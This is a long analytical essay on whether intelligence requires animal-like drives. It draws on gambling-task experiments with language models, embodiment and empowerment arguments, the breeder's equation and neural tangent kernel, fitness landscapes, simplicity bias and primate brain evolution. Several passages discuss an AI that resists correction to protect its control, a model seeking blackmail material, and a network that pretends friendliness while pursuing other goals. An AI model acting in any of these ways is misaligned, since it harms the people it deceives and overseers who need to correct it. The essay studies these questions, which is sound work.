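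Language models let researchers test minds that never had a body. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the card game to five language models and 120 people. They changed the wording and payoffs so that the models could not just rely on descriptions in their training text. All five models did significantly better than the people, finding the good decks sooner and choosing from them more consistently.

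Four of the five came close to the scores of two simple formulas that play almost perfectly. One of these, the upper confidence bound, chooses whichever deck has the highest value of

average result so far + c√(ln t / n),

where t is the number of cards turned so far, n is the number taken from that deck, and c sets the size of the second term. That term is a bonus for decks the player has rarely tried. A few lines of code with no emotions can therefore outplay healthy people at the game Damasio's patients failed. The formula does still have to rank the decks, and in that thin sense it needs some motivation.

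Researchers can also give a model an artificial version of the bodily signal. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), feeding emotion signals back into a small language model changed its choices in a simplified gambling task if the signals were strong enough. The signals guided the model usefully only if it also knew what its options had led to before. Such a signal can influence a decision, but the five models in the earlier experiment played well without an added one.

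In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, argue that being vulnerable and mortal could lead AI agents to cope with unfamiliar situations and care about others. Their argument uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. In a simple world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A dead agent can reach only one state, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high therefore has to stay alive and understand its surroundings. It also has a reason to look after others, because they can expand or limit its options. An agent that depends on reliable partners may come to treat them as part of the self it is protecting.

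The step from dependence to care is the weakest. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe helping others as "instrumentally valuable", and help given for that reason can stop when the partner is no longer useful. Byrnes raised the same problem about machines with selfish rewards. Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that the self expands to include partners, which might avoid the problem, but they outline a framework for studying this idea and do not report a machine that came to care about anyone.

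*Need is All You Need* (2022) reports an experiment based on Damasio's ideas. It used a classifier, a network that sorts items into categories, whose condition depended on the items it was sorting. Such networks adapted when the right way to sort the items changed. This suggests that vulnerability can help a learner, but it doesn't show that every capable learner needs it.

Designers who want machines to have something at stake would have to build it in. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that battery depletion, sensor damage or "loss of control authority" could serve as the equivalent of an animal's bodily needs. A machine built to avoid losing control might well resist correction. Self-protection would then have carried over from animals to AI because engineers copied it, not because intelligence required it.

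Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, answer Damasio by separating motivation from survival. They agree that an intelligent agent needs motivation, since it cannot pursue a goal unless it ranks some states above others. But they see survival as just one difficult, long-lasting goal that happened to require intelligence in animals. A sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could also require intelligence. Their example is a software agent that has to earn a set amount of money online by a deadline.

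The engineer Ali Minai argues in *Position Paper* (2025) that any generally intelligent agent needs curiosity, an urge to explore and a sense of self-preservation, because otherwise it could not succeed in a dangerous and changing world. He treats self-preservation as the agent's most basic drive and dominance-seeking as something that develops from it.

Much of Minai's argument follows from his definition of general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf. A machine that did all the research of a large university for its owners, and wanted nothing for itself, would not qualify. It would still be highly intelligent by Bostrom's narrower definition, which is the one that matters for the orthogonality thesis. Minai is right that an agent in a dangerous place has to avoid destruction, but an agent with almost any goal already has an instrumental reason to do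 so.

### Values and the frame problem

Francis Heylighen bases his argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* on the number of things an agent could consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Outside games and texts, there is no limit to what might happen next. An agent therefore cannot examine everything that might matter, which researchers call the frame problem.

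According to Heylighen, animals avoid the problem because their values act as filters. They perceive food, dangers and obstacles and largely ignore the background, so they never have to consider most of the world. He concludes that an intelligence truly separate from values would be overwhelmed before it could act.

There are too many possibilities for an agent to examine them all, but capable systems don't try to. Chess programs beat the best human players by searching a tiny fraction of the possible games and judging which positions look promising. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and a preference for promising positions fits that definition, though it concerns only pieces and squares. The frame problem therefore shows that a capable mind needs some values, in order to judge what deserves attention, but not that it needs any particular ones. A machine devoted to making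 paperclips would also have to notice some things and ignore others, and it would pick out things useful for making paperclips, such as wire.

Heylighen's second objection to a machine with a single goal is that it would face the frame problem again. Animals have many preferences that partly conflict, and he thinks this makes them adaptable. For example, fear can take over from hunger when a twig cracks. A machine that judged every step by its effect on paperclip production, he argues, could never list all the obstacles, which include termites, sunspots and nesting birds. Removing one obstacle can also create another, since metal beams that resist termites may rust.

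This is a good argument against calculating every action directly from a final goal. But a machine could have one final goal and still learn thousands of rough rules for pursuing it, as a chess program learns rules for winning. It could also do great harm by removing some of the obstacles to its goal, even if it couldn't remove them all.

Heylighen thinks language models avoid the frame problem by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. They learn which continuations of a text are plausible, and most published writing expresses views that its readers find acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will therefore produce something like "evil". He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh.

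At most, this would show that AI can inherit values from human data, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence needs them. The argument is also shaky for language models, because human writing includes threats, propaganda and the plans of fictional murderers, and a good predictor has to be able to continue those too. Heylighen himself warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, and he wants guardrails to prevent this. If blackmail can look like a plausible step, plausibility alone does not keep a model ethical. Experiments are needed to find out which of the values in its training text a model acts on.

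Like Zador and LeCun, Heylighen does not expect animal drives to carry over to AI, and he adds that people select AI for usefulness. So his claim that intelligence needs values is compatible with machines that have none of the drives he traces to evolution.

### Goals that a mind can represent

Other critics of the thesis begin with what it takes to have a goal. An observer can describe a thermostat as wanting a warm room, even though nothing in the thermostat represents a room. But an agent can represent its own goal only with concepts it has. A frog that can want a fly still can't want a fair election, because it has no concept of an election.

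These critics add that beliefs and goals have a common origin. Natural selection acted on what animals did, which depended on both what they believed and what they wanted. Training with rewards also acts on behaviour, and so shapes beliefs and goals together. The critics say it would be surprising if such a process made the two independent.

Bostrom and Armstrong already accept the point about concepts, since both make exceptions for goals that are too complicated. Every mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so some goals will be too large for even the most intelligent mind.

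But very many goals remain. Suppose a mind has 1,000 yes-or-no concepts, and each goal specifies exactly three of them, such as "red, round and not moving". There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 ways to choose the three concepts, and 2³ = 8 ways to require each to be present or absent, which makes about 1.3 billion goals. Ten times as many concepts would allow about a thousand times as many goals. The restriction loosens as the mind gains concepts, so it doesn't support the idea that high intelligence forces a mind towards a few drives.

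The restriction also does not favour social goals. It excludes goals that are too complicated, so it allows a simple one like counting sand. A machine needs some concept of loneliness to predict people well, but it can understand loneliness without feeling lonely or wanting company.

The argument from the common origin of beliefs and goals is stronger, because a given training process may produce only a small fraction of the possible combinations. But those combinations depend on the process, so the argument does not show that every intelligent mind must have a particular drive.

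### Learning from other people

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has the most social version of the claim. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) summarises his view that people, unlike other apes, are motivated to share intentions. People form joint goals, attend to things together and build common knowledge, and they find this rewarding in itself. Children collaborate for the sake of collaborating. Chimpanzees gesture to ask for things or to get attention, but do not seem to expect anyone to offer them helpful information.

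An argument about intelligence in general needs two further claims. The first is that human-level thinking depends on learning from others. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that accurate social learning lets knowledge accumulate over generations, so that a "collective brain" does what no individual could. The second is that learning from others depends on wanting to share attention with them. A child who took no interest in what adults were looking at would have trouble learning what their words meant.

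Language models support the first claim, since most of their abilities come from human writing, but are a counterexample to the second. An infant has to direct its own attention, and a social motive draws it towards people who can teach it. A network in training needs no such motive, because engineers supply the text and gradient descent adjusts the parameters. In the words of Fernando and colleagues, ChatGPT might understand language without wanting to be understood. They observe that it passes on the tradition of language but would not reinvent language if it had never encountered any.

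A social motive could still be necessary to create a culture. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language invent one together, known as homesign. This suggests a strong drive to communicate, although these children have seen other people use language and so do not start from nothing.

Fernando and colleagues also tested whether curiosity alone would make agents sociable, by simulating two agents moving around a circle. An agent received a buzz when it crossed the other agent, a "shadow" a fixed distance from the other agent, or a stationary object. Both agents received the buzz only when they crossed each other. A small network in each agent predicted, with confidence p, whether a buzz would come next. The curiosity reward was 1 − p for a correct prediction and pⁿ for a wrong one, so a confident prediction earned a high reward only if it was wrong.

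This reward did not lead the agents to prefer each other's company, even though another agent is harder to predict than a stationary object. They did seek each other out when the researchers rewarded reciprocal behaviour, such as imitating and being imitated. We can learn little about advanced thought from such a tiny simulated world, but the result suggests that sociability may need its own source, which designers could leave out. Finding out whether more social species are also more intelligent requires studies of animals.

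### Mathematics without a body or a group

AI systems now prove and disprove open mathematical conjectures. Heylighen acknowledges this success, and Ma and Narayanan point to earlier systems without bodies that discovered new mathematical algorithms, including faster ways to multiply matrices. None of these systems has to feed itself or keep the goodwill of a group. Research-level mathematics requires a great deal of planning and means-ends reasoning, so intelligence in Bostrom's sense does not require a body to maintain or companions to live with.

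The mathematics is a weaker test of Damasio's hypothesis than the card game. His patients kept most of their reasoning ability, and he used the hypothesis to explain their difficulty with personal decisions whose results were uncertain. An unemotional system could therefore prove theorems without contradicting the hypothesis. The card game is closer to the decisions he had in mind, and the language models did better than people at it.

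Heylighen treats mathematics as a closed world and cites early findings that AI agents do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions. Mathematics is closed in the sense that a proof is either right or wrong, but there are far too many possible arguments to search exhaustively. A system that finds new proofs therefore needs an effective way to pick out promising steps. It has to select them for mathematical relevance, which does not involve food, danger or rank. The poorer results on open-ended questions could have many causes, and they are not evidence that AI agents do worse because they lack a drive.

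Bakshi says that human intelligence is the only known case of general intelligence. Language models are not a fully independent second case, because they learned from text written by people who had bodies, friends and rivals. They show that an individual system can be very capable without its own body or group, but they don't show that minds without drives could have created mathematics from nothing. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves are closer to an independent case, but only in small worlds with fixed rules.

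A system without a body or a group could still have drives. A language model, for example, could have picked up a concern for survival or approval from its training text, and the proofs it writes would not show whether it had.

Finding proofs requires some motivation, because the system has to rank one line of attack above another. It also requires something that functions like curiosity, since a system that only repeated its most successful method would miss better ones. Upper confidence bound methods provide this by adding a bonus for rarely tried options. Self-preservation is easier to do without, because data centre staff can keep an AI system running, whereas a mathematician has to stay alive to finish a proof. Attachment and the desire for status may lead people to take up mathematics and persist with it, but no one has identified a step in a proof that a system can find only if it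 wants company or status.

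## Mathematical models of what selection and gradient descent can reach

A capable mind may not need attachment or a wish for status, but natural selection and gradient descent could still both tend to produce minds that have them. These drives might be a side effect of increasing intelligence through either process. Every gradual route to an intelligent mind without them might be blocked. Or minds with the drives might be simpler, so both processes produce them more often. Biologists have studied all three possibilities mathematically, and parts of the mathematics also apply to neural networks.

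### The breeder's equation

Selection for one trait often changes others, and biologists call such a side effect a correlated response. The standard model of it is the multivariate breeder's equation, also known as the Lande equation:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average value over one generation. β lists the selection gradients, which measure how strongly reproductive success depends on each trait while the others stay constant. G is the additive genetic variance–covariance matrix, a square table. Its diagonal entries are variances, which measure how much individuals differ in each trait because of genes whose effects add up. The other entries are covariances, which measure how far the genes that raise one trait also raise another. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, notes that the equation holds only under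 certain simplifying conditions.

According to *Developmental lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation*, covariances can arise either because a single gene affects several traits (pleiotropy) or because separate genes sit close together on a chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit them together.

Suppose that the animals in a population differ in problem-solving and sociability, that each trait has a genetic variance of 1, and that the covariance is 0.6. The equation then becomes:

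change in problem-solving = 1 × β₁ + 0.6 × β₂

change in sociability = 0.6 × β₁ + 1 × β₂

If selection favours problem-solving and sociability has no effect on reproductive success, β is (1, 0) and the response is (1, 0.6), so sociability still rises. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* divides such responses into a direct part, which comes from a trait's own variance, and an indirect part, which comes from its covariances with other traits. Here, the whole rise in sociability is indirect.

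Now suppose that selection acts against sociability, so that β is (1, −0.6). Problem-solving changes by 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 and sociability by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Selection can therefore improve problem-solving while keeping sociability constant, but the improvement is 36% slower than it would be without selection against sociability. More generally, if the covariance is r, the gradients (1, −r) keep sociability constant and raise problem-solving by 1 − r². This increase is 0.19 when r is 0.9 and about 0.02 when r is 0.99. When r is 1, both traits change by β₁ + β₂ whatever the gradients are, so selection cannot change one without the other.

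A patient breeder could therefore produce clever loners with any covariance below 1. A wild population would move in that direction only if sociability reduced its members' reproductive success. So if clever animals are usually sociable, it may be because nothing ever selected against their sociability. We can't determine whether that is the reason from the equation alone. We also need the real covariances, which biologists have to estimate from breeding experiments or family records.

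Predictions over many generations also depend on G staying the same. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* argues that G can't be stable over tens to hundreds of generations, even without selection, because new mutations and random changes in gene frequencies alter it unpredictably. *Analysis of historical selection in winter wheat* found that the equation was of limited practical use for inferring how breeders had selected in the past, partly because G had probably changed and partly because estimates of G are imprecise.

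Some parts of G seem to last. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* reports that the matrices for wing shape look similar in two groups of flies whose lineages separated about 64 million years ago. *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution* offers an explanation: if development keeps responding to genetic changes in the same way, variation keeps appearing in the same directions. When development itself evolves, new combinations of traits can become possible. A covariance of 1 therefore means that selection cannot separate two traits using the variation a population has now, though its descendants could still come to differ in one trait without differing in the other.

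### The counterpart for gradient descent

A very similar equation describes how a small step of gradient descent changes a network's behaviour. Let f be a list of the network's outputs, such as the scores it gives to various possible answers. The error L depends on the parameters θ only through these outputs. Let J be the table of slopes ∂f/∂θ, which gives the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope of the error with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ ∂L/∂f, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. One training step therefore changes the parameters by

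Δθ = −η Jᵀ ∂L/∂f

where η is again the step size. If the step is small, the outputs change by approximately J times this amount:

Δf = −η J Jᵀ ∂L/∂f = −η K ∂L/∂f

The neural tangent kernel, K = JJᵀ, measures how much outputs share parameters. Its entry for two outputs is the product of their slopes with respect to each parameter, summed over all parameters. The entry is large and positive if the same parameters push both outputs in the same direction, and zero if each output depends on different parameters. K takes the place of G in the breeder's equation, and −∂L/∂f, the direction in which training pushes each output, takes the place of β.

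A network with two parameters can reproduce the numbers in the animal example. Let its first output be θ₁ and its second 0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂. The diagonal entries of K are then 1 and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the entry that links the outputs is 0.6. Training that pushes only the first output upwards changes the outputs by η times (1, 0.6), because both depend on θ₁. Training that also pushes the second output downwards with strength 0.6 changes them by η times (0.64, 0), because θ₂ falls enough to cancel the rise from θ₁. If the second output were another copy of θ₁, no training could change one output without changing the other.

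Sociability in a language model would be a pattern in its answers to a huge number of prompts, most of which never appear in training. K links the answers that training measures to the ones it doesn't, so training on one skill can change behaviour that nobody was checking. Experiments on AI models have found such changes.

Once engineers check the behaviour, they can include it in the error measure. Suppose the error is half the sum of the squared differences between the two outputs above and their targets. With step size η, each training step multiplies the part of the gap that requires the outputs to move in the same direction by 1 − 1.6η, and the part that requires them to move in opposite directions by 1 − 0.4η. When η is 0.1, the first part halves in about 4 steps and the second in about 17. The coupling makes it slower to train the outputs apart but doesn't prevent it.

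The two equations have the same form, but that is no reason to expect G and K to contain the same numbers. G depends on which gene variants a population carries and how development turns them into traits, while K depends on the network's architecture, current parameters and data. If problem-solving and sociability had a covariance of 0.6 in crows, we could not infer the corresponding entry in K, which could be zero or negative. K also changes during training, because the slopes in J depend on the parameters. Engineers can change K on purpose by redesigning the network or holding some parameters fixed.

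A population of identical clones has no genetic variance (G = 0) and so cannot respond to selection, whereas gradient descent can change a single network. Both processes can change one trait as a side effect of changing another. But a link between two traits in animals would carry over to a network in this way only if some of the network's parameters happened to affect both traits, as some of the animals' genes do.

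### Blocked paths

The breeder's equation predicts a population's next step from its current state. It does not show whether many steps can lead to a very different design, because some of the intermediate stages may be less fit than the ones before them. Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape, a map on which each possible set of genes has a location and the height of the ground is its fitness. Selection moves populations uphill, so a valley can keep them from reaching a design on the other side.

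Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied how many mutational paths selection could follow to antibiotic resistance. Some bacteria survive penicillin and similar antibiotics because they have an enzyme that breaks the drug down. Five mutations in the gene for this enzyme together increase resistance to one such antibiotic, cefotaxime, by a factor of about 100,000. A lineage could acquire the five mutations in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The researchers built and tested all 32 combinations of the mutations and found that every step increased resistance in only 18 of the 120 orders. They also estimated that half of all evolving populations would follow one of the two to four most likely orders.

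The other 102 orders fail because a mutation's effect can depend on which others are already present. The mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down the drug but less stable. M182T makes it more stable but slightly worse at breaking down the drug. G238S alone increases resistance from 0.088 to 1.4 micrograms of the drug per millilitre, and adding M182T then increases it to 32. M182T alone brings no benefit, so selection can favour it after G238S but not as the first step.

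Most of the paths in this experiment were blocked, but a population could not get stuck before reaching the best combination, because each of the other 31 had at least one mutation available that would improve it. To argue that evolution could not produce a brilliant animal without social drives, one would therefore have to show that every path there from any plausible ancestor is blocked, not just most of them.

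The count also depends on which steps are possible. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reanalysed the data and found that 78 of the 120 orders are open if a lineage can also take neutral steps, which leave its resistance unchanged. Allowing two mutations to occur at once raises the number of possible paths to 450, of which 147 are open. But populations might rarely take the extra paths. If neutral steps are 1% as likely as beneficial ones, the chance that two populations follow the same path falls only from 7.8% to 7.4%.

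Studies of larger landscapes have found more ways around obstacles. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment on more than 260,000 variants of another bacterial enzyme. The landscape had many local peaks where a population could get stuck, yet many uphill paths still led to the highest one. Such paths may involve detours. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* found that the shortest usable paths to high peaks in another bacterial landscape averaged about 7.5 mutations, two more than the direct distance.

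Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, review such work and conclude that the ruggedness of a landscape poorly predicts whether populations can reach its high peaks. The number of uphill paths can be a poor predictor too. In one model, giving each gene more possible variants created more uphill paths to the highest peak but made a population less likely to arrive there, because the number of paths leading elsewhere grew faster. An uphill path can also be too long for a population to complete. A theorist constructed a landscape with a single peak and only 120 sites that can mutate, where a population that improved once every second would need more time to reach the peak than has passed since the Big Bang. Nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature.

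Gradient descent avoids some of these barriers. Every ancestor of a living animal had to survive and reproduce, but a half-trained network can be useless without ending the training process. Gradient descent also adjusts a huge number of parameters at once, and it can get stuck at a poor solution only if no available direction reduces the error. *Dynamic Landscapes* (2012) credits the biologist Ronald Fisher with the same point about evolution, that in a space with many dimensions most apparent peaks turn out to be saddle points, from which some direction still leads uphill. If each direction had an independent 50% chance of offering no improvement, all of them would fail about once in a thousand cases with ten directions and once in a million with twenty. The directions in a real network are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates why extra parameters help.

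Gradient descent still faces other barriers. Suppose two parameters, x and y, can each take any value from 0 to 1, and a network's performance is 3xy − x − y. Performance is 0 if both are 0, and 1 if both are 1. But raising either one slightly from 0 makes performance worse, so gradient descent will stay there unless some other parameter provides a way around. A bacterium could cross a similar gap by acquiring two mutations at once. Gradient descent also stalls where small changes don't affect performance. A network that never solves a certain kind of problem never earns a reward for it that could guide improvement, just as a rudimentary wheel that doesn't turn gives an animal no advantage that selection could favor. Engineers can often fix this by starting with easier problems or by training the network on worked solutions.

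A designer who knows what to build can ignore the landscape. Weinreich and colleagues did this by making all 32 combinations directly, including some that selection would probably never have produced on the way to the best one. AI developers cannot do the same with a capable network because they rely on gradient descent to set its parameters.

If evolution can't reach an intelligent, unsociable animal because the intermediate animals would die or leave few young, AI training has no equivalent barrier. But if the reason is that intelligence is hard to learn without some early social motive, gradient descent might meet a similar barrier. Biologists have mapped fitness landscapes for single enzymes and short stretches of DNA, but not for minds, so no one knows whether the path to such an animal is blocked, or why.

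### Simplicity bias

Selection and training can only use designs that arise, and some arise far more often than others. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a search process to find outcomes with short descriptions more often than complicated ones. Both evolution and neural networks seem to have this bias, which is one of the better reasons to think they might produce similar minds.

The usual explanation involves a monkey typing at random on a keyboard with M keys. The probability that it types a particular sequence of 1,000 digits is 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰. But suppose a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program. A 21-character program can print "01" 500 times, and the monkey will type it with probability 1 in M²¹. Random programs therefore produce patterned outputs much more often than patternless ones.

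The length of the shortest program that produces an output is its Kolmogorov complexity. No method can calculate this exactly in every case, so researchers use an estimate, K̃, which often comes from how far a compression program can shrink a description of the output. (It has no connection with the matrix K.) The simplicity bias bound is

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b)

where P(x) is the probability that a random input, such as a random set of genes or parameters, produces the output x. The constants a and b depend on the system but not on the particular output. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that an output can have, and 20 extra bits divide it by about a million.

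In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with simulated evolution. The genes in their model described square tiles that stick together, much as proteins assemble into larger structures. Selection favoured shapes made of 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 possible shapes of that size were equally fit. The 17 most symmetrical shapes make up about a millionth of the possibilities, yet they accounted for about 30% of the outcomes. Because the shapes were equally fit, this bias came from mutation rather than selection. Mutations produced symmetrical shapes far more often because those shapes take less information to specify. The researchers found similar biases in real protein complexes and in the folded shapes of RNA molecules.

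Neural networks also have a mapping, from a list of parameters to a function, which is a rule that gives an answer for each possible input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. When the researchers chose the parameters at random, some functions came up vastly more often than others, and all the common ones were simple.

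The bound implies that if a suitable system is much more likely to produce some functions than others, the likely ones will be simple, but it doesn't explain why a network would have such a bias. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) partly explains this with a proof for the perceptron, a network with a single layer. For a basic perceptron with seven binary inputs and random parameters, the number of input combinations that get the answer "yes" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. Only one function answers "no" to every combination, so its probability is 1 in 128. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, its probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

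Those results concern networks with random parameters, but the bias also affects training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better than chance when the correct function was simple. When the researchers weakened the simplicity bias by starting from more widely spread parameters, the networks learned more complicated functions and made more mistakes.

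Even a strong bias toward simple functions does not make complex functions rare as a group. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability of any one function but doubles the number of functions, so the two effects nearly cancel. In the more strongly biased networks, random parameters were almost equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity, and the training examples determined how complex the learned function was.

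Later work has made the limits of the bound clearer. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, stress that it is only an upper limit. Complicated outputs must be rare, but many simple ones are rare too, and some are impossible. When they picked pairs of outputs evenly from four systems and guessed that the simpler one was more common, they were right 63% to 80% of the time. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, studied sequences from a simple equation that can behave chaotically. The bias weakened as they added measurement noise and was absent when the equation was at its most chaotic.

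There is less evidence for simplicity bias in whole organisms than in molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the bias in biomorphs, branching figures that Dawkins invented as a simple model of how bodies develop, but says that clear evidence from real development will be harder to obtain. In Srivastava and colleagues' computer model of leaf growth, a bias towards simple shapes could explain evolutionary trends even without selection. Nobody has shown such a bias for brains or motives.

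A preference for simplicity would favour social drives if a mind with those drives were the simplest way to produce the behaviour that selection or training requires. The simplicity of the drives themselves would not be enough, since a wish to count sand is simple too. What counts as simple also depends on the starting point, so natural selection and gradient descent can both favour simple solutions and still produce different minds. An animal that already bonds with its young might need only a few genetic changes to bond with companions as well, whereas a network with random parameters has no such bond to extend.

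### Genome size and friendliness

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of their book's online supplement, that natural selection and gradient descent would differ over friendliness. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Natural selection had to specify a whole brain within that limit. In their account, our ancestors benefited from looking friendly, and genes that made them genuinely friendly were a simple way to achieve this, whereas a complete guide to when and how to lie would not have fitted in the genome.

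Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, so it can store a vast number of conversational patterns and needs the shortcut less. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think a network could learn to seem friendly without caring about anyone. They compare this to predicting what drunk people will say, which doesn't require getting drunk.

Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model that Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example, takes up more than a thousand times as much storage as the genome. Its 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 810 gigabytes.

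But the genome did not need to contain instructions for lying, because people can learn to lie. Pope emphasised that genes set up innate rewards and a brain that learns. A child who found personal gain strongly rewarding and was generally good at learning could work out when deception pays off. The genes for that might take up no more room than genes for real concern about others, which Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to specify. A small genome therefore doesn't clearly favour real friends over skilled pretenders. Other animals' brains also had to fit into a genome, yet Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that most evolved animals are not like humans in this respect, and that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs.

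The argument is stronger where it relies on timing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that our ancestors had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to tell when lying was safe. Real honesty could then have become established before calculated honesty was possible. But the same could happen in a network, which may learn to be helpful early in training, before it can plan a deception. We would need experiments to find out whether anything like real concern would form at that stage and survive the rest of training.

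Having many parameters doesn't free a network from the pressure towards simplicity either. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, but think it is much weaker than natural selection's. A network's size alone is not enough to establish that difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network is large enough to represent every function in question, adding parameters should hardly change how likely each function is. A network can have room for an elaborate pretence and still be much more likely to learn something simpler.

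It is hard to say whether genuine or pretended friendliness would be simpler in a network. Both require an understanding of what people want. Genuine friendliness also requires a goal of helping them get it, while pretending requires some other goal and the ability to see when pretending would help. A capable planner needs little extra machinery for that, because it can work out the value of pretending from its goal, and the other goal might be easier to specify than concern for people. No one has measured how long these descriptions are. Even if genuine friendliness had the shorter one, it might not be more probable, because Alaskandarani and Dingle's results show that a short description doesn't guarantee a high probability.

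A network might also respond kindly in familiar situations without either a general concern for people or a hidden aim, if it relies mostly on fairly shallow patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares make a "wild guess" that Llama 3.1 405B is mostly an enormous collection of such patterns, which overlap and work together, with some deeper structures among them. The model can perform at most about 500 steps in sequence for each word or part of a word it produces, unless it writes out its reasoning and builds on that. Yudkowsky and Soares were already less confident that this description fitted the models of 2025, and it fits even less well now that AI agents carry out tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

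## Animals: species comparisons, breeding experiments and simulated evolution

The equations for selection and gradient descent describe how a link between two traits would behave, but they can't show whether intelligence and sociability are linked. Biologists have compared hundreds of species to find out, and their answers depend a good deal on what they measure.

### The social brain hypothesis

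The human brain accounts for about 20% of the body's resting energy use in adults and 66% at its peak in childhood, according to *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022). Natural selection should shrink an organ that uses this much energy unless it brings some benefit, and biologists disagree about what the benefit was.

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) proposed that primates evolved their intelligence to live with other primates. He compared evolution to Henry Ford, who supposedly sent inspectors to scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed, and ordered worse kingpins when he learned that they always had years of life left. Humphrey thought natural selection was at least as effective at removing excess, so if primates seem cleverer than they need to be to find food,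 they must need the cleverness for something else. He also thought that, because of this origin, people and other primates approach even lifeless things with styles of thinking that suit social problems.

In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared group size and several ecological variables with the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which is heavily involved in learning and planning. Primates with a relatively large neocortex lived in larger groups, but the ecological variables showed no such link. Dunbar suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can track. According to the online summary *Dunbar 1992 Neocortex Size and Group Size*, the ratio of neocortex to the rest of the brain accounted for 76% of the variation in group size among 36 genera. Applied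 to people, the same relationship predicts groups of about 150.

Alex DeCasien found this convincing as an undergraduate, but as a doctoral student noticed that two later studies contradicted each other while both claiming to support the hypothesis. One found the largest brains in monogamous primates, the other in species in which both sexes have several mates. DeCasien describes what followed in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) used a much larger sample, of 144 species by Grabowski and colleagues' count. After allowing for body size and for how closely the species are related, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size. Fruit is scattered in space and time and often has to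 be peeled, so finding and eating it may take more thought than eating leaves. It also provides more energy for a large brain.

Two years later, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) showed in *Whatever you want* how fragile all such results are. They took 40 primate species and six popular explanations for brain size, including the number of females in a group, the share of fruit in the diet, and lifespan. They used every combination of the six to build 63 statistical models of whole-brain size and 63 of neocortex size. Each explanation appeared in 32 models of each kind. For the whole brain, fruit was statistically significant in 26 of its 32 models and female group size in only 4. For the neocortex, female group size was significant in all 32 and fruit in none.

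Wartel and colleagues also reran the 2017 analysis. Group size became significant with a different set of brain measurements, and diet stopped being significant with updated figures for diet and the other predictors. The predicted human group size fell from Dunbar's 150 to 22, with a 95% prediction interval from almost zero to about 310 million. They concluded that the evidence did not justify treating any of these explanations as the main one.

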